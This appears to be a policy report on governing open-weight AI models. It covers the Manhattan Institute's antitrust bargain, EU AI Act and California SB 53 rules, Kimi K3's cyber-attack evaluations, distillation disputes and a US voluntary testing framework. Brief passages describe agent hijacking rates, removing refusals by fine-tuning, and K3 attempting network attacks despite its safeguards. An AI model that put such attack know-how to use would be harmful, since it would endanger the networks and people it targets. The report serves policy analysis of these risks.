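A developer can improve these odds by choosing recipients carefully and marking each copy to help trace the source of a leak. Tse and colleagues caution that people can remove such marks with some effort. Encryption that lets the weights run only on authorised hardware would be better, but nobody has shown that it works for the largest models. The size of current models offers little protection. At one byte per weight, even a model with 800 billion weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive, although running it would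 require expensive equipment.

Approved downloads are therefore best for models whose leak would be unfortunate but tolerable, such as one its developer expects to publish in a few months. If a leak would be disastrous, a sandbox is safer because researchers never receive a copy. A sandbox would still allow many experiments but would not suit a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers.

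### The Manhattan Institute's bargain

Risk tiers specify when a developer must not publish a model's weights, but they give it no reason to publish a model that passes. Manhattan Institute scholars Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer address this in the institute's October 2026 policy memo, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. They argue that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them and choose Chinese models instead.

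Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models, Chinese companies handled more than 45 per cent of weekly use by April 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses, so China's share of the whole market may be lower than its share on OpenRouter.

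The leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security. The memo proposes a trade with these terms:

- A developer that claimed the protection could cooperate with its competitors on safety and against theft and distillation.
- In return, it would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models.
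- The releases would follow a predictable schedule, so that customers could rely on them.
- An independent evaluation would come first, and the developer would publish a model only if it passed.

The timing matters because one release every two years would be predictable but useless to most customers. The obvious way to enforce the bargain is to withdraw the protection from a developer that stops publishing. This would penalize the developer only if it still needed to cooperate. Other companies might also become reluctant to share information with a partner that could suddenly lose its protection.

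Other proposals would require different models to be released. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want large developers to publish small "analog" models, trained in a similar way to their largest closed models and distilled from them, so that outside researchers could study safety on the small versions. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, asks for much more in *An open letter to Dario* (2026), addressed to Amodei. Gold's proposed law would make companies release open weights for any model they offer to the public, but not for internal models. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of Fable on the day it launched. Under the Manhattan Institute's bargain, which falls between these two proposals, developers would release competitive models, but only after the models passed a safety check.

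### How much the antitrust protection is worth

The trade works only if developers want the protection more than they dislike publishing weights. It is unclear whether they do, because they may already be free to cooperate on security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. In a 2014 policy statement, the government had already reassured companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

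Developers can answer that an official's opinion gives them less certainty than a statute. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within AI companies that working together would attract scrutiny. Lawfare suggests this concern may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025.

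The protection would be more valuable if it covered agreements to slow AI development, which Amodei called for in September 2026. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat these as agreements between competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections cover them only partly. But a broad exemption would be dangerous, because a company that agrees with its competitors to delay a risky model may also be agreeing not to compete.

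A narrow antitrust exemption may not persuade a developer to publish its models, while a broad one might reduce competition enough to outweigh the public benefit of the weights. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed bill to ensure that antitrust law does not discourage legitimate cooperation on AI security. If Congress passed it without requiring publication, developers would already have antitrust protection and little reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's terms.

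No AI company, antitrust specialist or open-model developer appears to have replied publicly to the memo, but their views on antitrust protection in general suggest that it would face opposition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Before the memo appeared, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) had called the request for an exemption a ruse.

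A duty to publish weights would create competition for the companies that received the exemption, which would answer some of these critics but not those who think no exemption is necessary. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies cited their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. A company that can pause on its own does not need an antitrust exemption to do so, though it may fear losing business to competitors that keep going.

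### Whether a suitable model exists

The memo concedes that the range of suitable models is narrow, because a model must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its developer's intellectual property.

The first requirement limits how old the model can be. Suppose that the best Chinese open model always matches the best American closed model of *L* months earlier. An American developer publishes a model's weights *d* months after its closed launch, and repeats this every *k* months with its newest eligible model. Just before each new release, its latest open model is *d* + *k* months old. That model stays ahead of the Chinese one only if *d* + *k* is less than *L*, and draws level if they are equal:

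| Chinese lag | Longest wait before publishing, with a release every three months | With a release every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | One month | Impossible |
| Six months | Three months | None |
| Seven months | Four months | One month |

Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models trailed closed American ones by just over four months. At that lag, a developer would have to publish its models about a month after launch, four times a year, to stay ahead continuously. That would leave evaluators little time to test each model and defenders little time to use it before it was published. A longer delay would be safer but would let Chinese models take the lead between releases.

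The zone is wider if an American model does not have to be the best. The memo says customers choose Chinese models mainly for their price, and the licences are also more permissive. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, against 29 per cent of American ones. A slightly weaker American model with low running costs and a permissive licence might therefore attract many customers. Hospitals and government agencies that distrust Chinese software might accept an even weaker one.

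They have some reason for their distrust. In a 2025 government evaluation, attackers could hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on two American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously flawed code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The memo acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a Chinese state backdoor, a hidden weakness planted on purpose.

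These findings are about the safety of a model's users, whereas the second requirement is mostly about the safety of everyone else. A business may be safer using an American model that resists hijacking. The memo's evidence is a good reason to have trustworthy American open models, but it does not show that publishing them would be safe.

The requirement about intellectual property is probably the hardest to meet. Publishing a model gives competitors its weights, so they no longer need to distill it. Even if the model revealed no secrets about newer ones, it would compete with its developer's own service. According to the memo, hosting companies will likely push the price of open models towards the cost of computing, which helps customers but reduces the developer's profits. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and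 Anthropic "don't have huge moats" and are vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

A developer would lose little by publishing a model it had already retired, but few customers would want it. The developer could also publish a smaller model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer and as Upadhyay and colleagues recommend. Small models carry less risk and reveal less, and many businesses could run them on their own machines. The zone therefore probably exists for small and medium-sized models that only have to be good value. It is much less likely to exist for a model that has to beat the strongest Chinese one on difficult programming, since that ability also helps hackers.

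### When a model fails its evaluation

The proposals differ most when a developer has finished a useful model and the evaluators decide that it is too dangerous to publish:

| Proposal | What happens after a failure | How the weights could still become public |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Credentialed researchers may download the model, or people use it in a sandbox | Better safeguards make a wider release acceptable |
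| Tse and colleagues, yellow zone | The developer offers staged, approved or hosted access | A later evaluation moves the model to green |
| Tse and colleagues, red zone | The developer suspends release | A later evaluation finds that the model no longer crosses a red line |
| Toh and Jain, top tier | Vetted organisations use the model under supervision | An independent body moves it to a lower tier |
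| Manhattan Institute | The developer does not publish the model on the scheduled date | The model passes a later evaluation |

The tier systems give at least some people access to most models that fail, but they set no deadline for a model in the middle tier. They could add a date by which an independent body must approve the release or explain its refusal.

Under the Manhattan Institute's bargain, a developer's antitrust protection creates a problem after a failure, whether the developer keeps it or loses it. If the developer keeps the protection, it gets the benefit without having to publish anything, so it might put little effort into making the open version safe. If it loses the protection, it can no longer cooperate with other companies without antitrust risk just when it has found a dangerous capability, and it has a reason to pressure the evaluators.

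A better rule would let the developer keep the protection for security work but require it to publish a substitute on the scheduled date. The substitute could be a smaller model or a version without the dangerous knowledge, if it passed the same evaluation. Customers would still get open models regularly, and the developer could not avoid its obligation to publish by repeatedly failing the evaluation. A substitute would be easier to produce when the danger was biological than when it was hacking.

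None of these rules would stop a developer who isn't bound by them from publishing an equally dangerous model. Z.ai helped write the November framework, which is encouraging because its models are among those that matter most, but the framework is voluntary. The Manhattan Institute's bargain depends less on Chinese restraint because it is meant to compete with Chinese models.

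## Open-model exemptions in European and Californian law

Z.ai follows the November framework voluntarily, but it must comply with the European Union's AI Act if it offers a model there, because the Act applies to developers wherever they are based. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, except for the most advanced models. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, in 2025. None of the three texts bans open weights, and all of them put the duties about severe risk on the largest developers and leave small ones mostly alone.

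### Which duties open models escape

The relevant part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and can be built into other companies' products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes about that many operations. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

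The duties fall on the provider, which is usually the developer:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open or closed model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
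| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission about the model | No | No | Yes |
| Test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The exemption covers documentation that publishing the model partly replaces. Anyone can examine a published model, so its developer has less need to describe it privately to regulators and customers. But the weights do not reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the two duties about training data still apply.

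Small teams seem able to meet these remaining duties. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five published training summaries, most of them from open-source developers. Four met the Act's standard, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. The five developers chose to comply early, so they are not a representative sample, but they show that the work does not require a large legal department.

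### What counts as open source

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the exemption requires a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use.

The Commission interprets the licence condition strictly. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids sharing the model, or requires large users to obtain another licence. The developer also cannot charge for the model, even if only businesses pay and universities use it free, but it can sell optional support and extra tools.

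Some well-known open-weight models would probably fail this test. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that it also imposes branding obligations on very large users. These terms resemble the Commission's examples of disqualifying restrictions. If they do disqualify K3, Moonshot would have to give regulators and customers full documentation even if the model posed no systemic risk.

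The Commission lets developers add some safeguards without losing the exemption. A developer may verify users before they download a model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by nationality. The licence may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. But the licence must let whoever downloads the model pass it on, so an identity check covers only the first download.

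### Where the exemption ends

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or society. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the transparency of an openly licensed model is not a sufficient reason to exclude its provider from the rules. Although anyone can inspect a published open model for its ability to help with a biological weapon, the developer must still do so before publishing it.

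A model comes under these rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

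A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to provide the evidence and meet the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, although they count towards the duty to reduce risk. This rule is sensible for open weights, because some people who download them will remove the safeguards.

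The definition of high-impact capabilities has a weakness. The Commission says the term does not refer to a fixed level of ability, and it expects the level to change as models improve. An open developer several months behind the frontier could therefore argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The presumption at 10^25 operations limits this problem because the developer has to produce evidence against it. But if the Commission repeatedly accepted the argument, the standard could gradually rise, like the baseline for marginal risk, unless the Commission also considered absolute risk.

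### Three open models under the Act

Suppose two developers publish models under a qualifying licence and a third company modifies one of them. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight per token of training data.

1. The small model has 8 billion weights and learns from 4 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, so it is a general-purpose model but far below the systemic-risk threshold. Its developer needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and escapes the rest.
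2. The large model uses 60 billion weights at a time and learns from 50 trillion tokens. This takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Its developer loses the exemption and has every duty in the table, starting with notification.
3. A legal-software company fine-tunes the large model on 10 billion tokens of contracts, which takes about 3.6 × 10^21 operations. The Commission normally treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training computing, which here is 6 × 10^24. The company is far below that and has no duties as a model provider, although the Act's separate rules for AI products may apply to what it sells.

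To become a provider, the legal-software company would have to train the model on almost 17 trillion tokens. It would then also have the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission presumes that a modified systemic-risk model is as capable as the original. Its duties to document the model and training data would cover only the company's own changes.

The one-third rule protects ordinary users of open models, but the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Retraining the large model on as much text about biological threats as *Deep Ignorance* used would take about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/55,000 of the threshold. Someone could therefore make the model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. That person might be committing a crime, but the AI Act's rules for model providers would not apply to them.

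This leaves some responsibility with the original developer. The Commission explains that the duties pass to the modifier after a very large modification because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how it will change the risk. This reasoning implies that developers should consider smaller modifications before release. For an open model with systemic risk, those would include an attacker fine-tuning it for harm, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

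### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's new powers, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a smaller developer with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would therefore be 30 per cent of turnover.

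The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. One group concerned safety and the other copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the first group went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the second to about twenty. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the second group alone at more than thirty companies, and says they had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks.

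Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies received questions. The Commission has not published the full list, and no public account names a company it questioned about an open-weight model. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the Commission probably questioned at least one company that does so. But the questions may have been about the copyright obligations, from which open models are not exempt. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission has yet tested the systemic-risk exception on an open model.

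By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports no finding of a breach and no penalty against OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some open developers have accepted the safety rules voluntarily. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, a set of measures that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Act's duties still apply to Meta, but the Commission says companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

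Developers that offered a model in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta gets this extra time for Llama 4, and DeepSeek gets it for the original R1. OpenAI does not get it for gpt-oss, which it published three days after the cut-off, nor do the developers of newer models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open.

### SB 1047 and its objectors

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and other models that performed about as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to determine that the model would not have certain hazardous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could not do so needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. It also had to certify its compliance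 to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury.

Open-model developers objected most strongly to two parts of the bill. Early drafts defined a full shutdown to include copies and derivatives, but a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The bill also made the original developer responsible for hazards in modified versions. Meta said this would deter companies from publishing weights. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Fortune that the bill would harm open-source developers and the universities that depend on them. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, argued that the state should regulate harmful applications instead of the technology itself.

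Wiener accepted several changes to meet these objections:

| Objection | Amendment |
|---|---|
| A developer cannot shut down downloaded copies | The shutdown duty covers only models and copies that the developer controls |
| Small developers might fall under the bill as training gets cheaper | Training must also cost more than $100 million |
| A developer should not answer for a model that someone else has substantially retrained | Responsibility passes to a modifier who uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spends more than $10 million |
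| Honest mistakes about safety could lead to prosecution | The legislature removed the perjury penalty and required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" |

The first of these amendments fully resolved the shutdown objection, but the third resolved only part of the complaint about modified copies. A criminal could remove a model's refusals for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still need to have taken reasonable care to prevent severe harm from that version. The final bill also prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm, so a developer might have been able to offer a model through its own service but not to publish the weights.

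Supporters could reply that this was the purpose of the bill. A developer can take reasonable care and still have its model misused, and it could have cited worst-case tests as evidence of that care. The bill also would have affected few companies. Meta said it used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model, so even this model fell well below the threshold. Objectors worried mostly about future releases and how a court would interpret "reasonable" after a disaster.

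Anthropic had proposed many of the August amendments and afterwards told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. The amendments therefore satisfied Anthropic, a closed developer, more than they satisfied Meta, the leading American publisher of open weights.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's basic functions regardless of whether people used it in risky settings. He did not rely on the case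 for open weights, so the veto left the dispute about modified copies unresolved.

### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to study the question, and their 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the computing used to fine-tune a model as well as to train it. Any developer above that threshold must publish a report on each new model at release. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk. These risks include a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

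Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) lists other provisions. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and employees who disclose serious risks get legal protection. The state will also set up CalCompute, a public computing consortium for start-ups and researchers that was already part of SB 1047. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter asked for similar public computing power, so the law offers open developers some help along with its new duties.

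SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but its duties are light enough that open developers can meet them. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights requires the same report as launching a closed service. A large developer must describe how it protects its unreleased weights, but it may still choose to publish them. The law does not require a shutdown capability or annual outside audits. Someone who fine-tunes a published model becomes a frontier developer only if their own computing crosses the law's threshold.

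In exchange, Californians lost the main protection in SB 1047. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it can publish a dangerous model if its published framework permits this. It can be fined up to $1 million for breaking that framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk. The law does give outsiders better information about the developer's decision.

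When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it can disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is not an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's open model. This rule is stricter than the way developers usually assess marginal risk, and it keeps them from treating dangerous information as harmless just because earlier models already provide it.

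### Cheaper training and distillation

Both laws set thresholds for training compute because developers can estimate it before training, whereas they can measure dangerous abilities only later. These thresholds also spare universities and start-ups from expensive tests. In 2024 and 2025, training with large amounts of compute was a fair sign that a model was among the most capable, but this relationship weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

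DeepSeek had already shown this by January 2025. It built R1 on V3, which it reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion weights active for each token. By the same estimate as above, that takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1 still competed with some of the best American reasoning models. Newsom's objection also applies to SB 53, but a wrong threshold does less damage there because the duties are lighter.

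The gap may be growing. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports Moonshot's claim that its new design gives 2.5 times as much intelligence for the same amount of computing. If that is true, matching a model that once took 10^25 operations would take only 4 × 10^24. Even if the real gain is smaller, such gains add up over several generations.

Distillation creates a larger gap in the European rule. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data from the original model, but not the computing used to train that model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, partly on 100 billion tokens written by a closed model that uses 200 billion weights for each token. Generating those tokens takes about two operations per weight per token, or 4 × 10^22. This adds 1 per cent to the new model's total, which remains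 below half the threshold even if the closed model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

The American government believes that this happens often. FinanzNachrichten's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting abilities from American models, which could save them billions of dollars. China called the claims groundless. Counting the original model's computing would be a poor solution, because a small company that distilled a harmless assistant from a large model would face the same duties as the large model's developer. The small company often could not find out how much computing the original model used, since closed developers rarely publish it.

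The AI Act's partial remedy is that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks. SB 53 grants no comparable power. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

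The Commission's power to designate models makes the European design better suited to open weights, provided the Commission acts in time. A designated provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the Commission waits until a cheap model has appeared on Hugging Face and testers have examined it, the developer will have to assess risks that it can no longer contain. It would work better if developers below the computing threshold ran a few short, standard tests for hacking and biology before release, and only those whose models scored above a set level had to do more.

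### Duties after the weights are public

Several of the EU's systemic-risk duties continue throughout a model's life, and an open developer can carry them out only in part:

- It can test its old weights with new methods of fine-tuning and publish warnings, but it cannot make anyone act on them.
- It can report a serious incident if it learns of one, but nobody has to tell it.
- It can protect the weights from theft before release, after which there is nothing left to steal.
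- If the Commission orders a recall, it can remove its own download page and ask European hosts to do the same, but it cannot recover existing copies.

Developers could not comply with these duties if a regulator enforced them literally, which was the original complaint about the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. A regulator could reasonably expect a developer to keep testing, maintain an address for reports of misuse, and tell hosts and other developers about serious problems. Hosts can help with a recall, but the guidelines do not treat a site where a developer uploads its model as the provider.

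Foreign developers can also limit their duties by clearly excluding the EU from their licences. The Commission then treats a European company that builds the model into a product as the provider instead, which gives it a company it can fine. But the European company did not train the model and may be unable to explain how the developer tested it. People can also still download the weights elsewhere.

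The most effective time to apply the rules is therefore before publication, but it is unclear how far the AI Act applies then. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt whether the Act covers accidents during testing of an unreleased model, since it generally excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. The guidelines are clearer about planning, since they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, require early notification, and encourage developers to cooperate with the AI Office during training. For an open model, the AI Office should check the worst-case tests during that period.

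Early checks would also make it fairer to hold the original developer partly responsible for modified copies. A developer cannot control what strangers do with its weights, but it can run a worst-case test before publishing them. If it ran that test honestly and the result was safe, it should not be liable for an attack that depended on a method nobody knew at the time. If it skipped the test, or published the model despite a bad result, its defence would be much weaker. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 states this rule. The final version of SB 1047 came close, but its "reasonable care" standard left the courts to decide how much testing was enough.

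## Kimi K3 and the White House testing framework

The AI Act and SB 53 have little power over a developer with no business in Europe or California, although people in both places can download its weights. Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 from Beijing in July 2026, is a good test of whether a compromise can work when a developer is not part of it. While American officials were deciding how to respond to K3, they were also finishing a voluntary testing programme for advanced models, and they excluded open-weight models from it.

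### How K3 compared with closed models

Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted the launch, so at least some Chinese officials welcomed it.

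UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They tested K3 on 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They also ran it ten times on the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
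| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

GLM-5.2, released a month before K3, reached step 11 on average. On the browser tasks, which give credit for partial progress, it scored 24 per cent and K3 scored 32 per cent.

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who can try seven times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once, though defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it initial access.

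The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do, to measure the models' full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table shows a large gap in ability, but the gap between what a criminal could get from K3 and from the public version of a closed model may therefore be smaller.

### The distillation dispute

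On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (Reuters, 2026) adds that in April the State Department had ordered a diplomatic campaign about Chinese distillation. Kratsios did not publish his evidence, as researchers interviewed in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out.

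The dates also suggest that Moonshot had little time to base all of K3 on Fable's answers, though it could have used them late in training. The Commerce Department's order kept Fable offline from 12 to 30 June, and Moonshot launched K3 sixteen days after Fable came back online.

Anthropic published more detailed allegations in September. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, the company found that Moonshot had secretly sent nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, mainly to the Opus model, and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted 5,380 fraudulent accounts and believes that Moonshot used the answers for training. This evidence, which comes from a competitor, is stronger support for the claim that Moonshot distilled American models than for the claim that it distilled Fable for K3.

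Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report, but the Chinese government issued a public denial. The Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said on 27 July that the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain their quality. This argument is weak because a developer can distill a hosted model as soon as it is available.

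The dispute matters for compromises because a closed model's outputs may help to produce an open competitor. If so, developers have to protect those outputs as well as the model's weights during a defender-first window. Fake accounts are harder to use when access is limited to a small group of vetted users, as in Glasswing, than after a general commercial launch.

### Restricting Chinese models or supporting American ones

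American officials had already considered blacklisting Chinese developers and making hosts liable for breaches. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that, after K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist for Moonshot. In Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, an official said the blacklist discussions were preliminary. However, the Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation into how Chinese companies obtained advanced chips. In 2025, the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director had considered a milder option, an official advisory discouraging businesses from using Chinese models.

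Other officials preferred to compete. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference in August that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also opposed regulation in general, saying that any rules would be obsolete within 48 hours. Bessent disagreed at least in part, having proposed an independent AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves.

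These responses address different problems, and none of them would stop a criminal from using K3. Sanctions punish a company for what it allegedly took, a warning protects businesses from a model that might leak their data or write insecure code, and support for American models gives customers an alternative.

### The voluntary testing programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, asking AI companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order expressly rules out using the review programme to create a mandatory licence or permit. Officials wrote a framework to carry out the order and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House on 4 August.

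Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. A developer gives the government a model for a 30-day review. During that time it keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they want models as close to final as possible because an early version might behave differently. "Trusted partners" may also get early access, which could give defenders a short head start, but companies were not told who would qualify.

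The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and the tests for cyber ability are classified under the order. A company outside the meeting could not tell whether its next model would be covered.

News reports differed on whom the exemption for open models was meant to help. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story carried by the Straits Times, emphasises that the government would not test Chinese companies' open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe a programme for leading American products that exempts lower-cost ones. Both descriptions fit the definition Axios reported, under which a covered model has to be closed. The framework therefore leaves out every open model, including those from American developers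 such as Meta and Nvidia. Bloomberg stressed China because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so all of these accounts depend on unnamed people who knew about the meeting. The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the conservative Daily Signal, that officials told companies at the same meeting that they might add open models to the framework later. On 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

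### Reasons for the exemption

Chinese developers would probably have ignored the White House testing framework. Companies take part to stay on good terms with the American government, and a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never the right tool for K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models, because it depends on cooperation before release.

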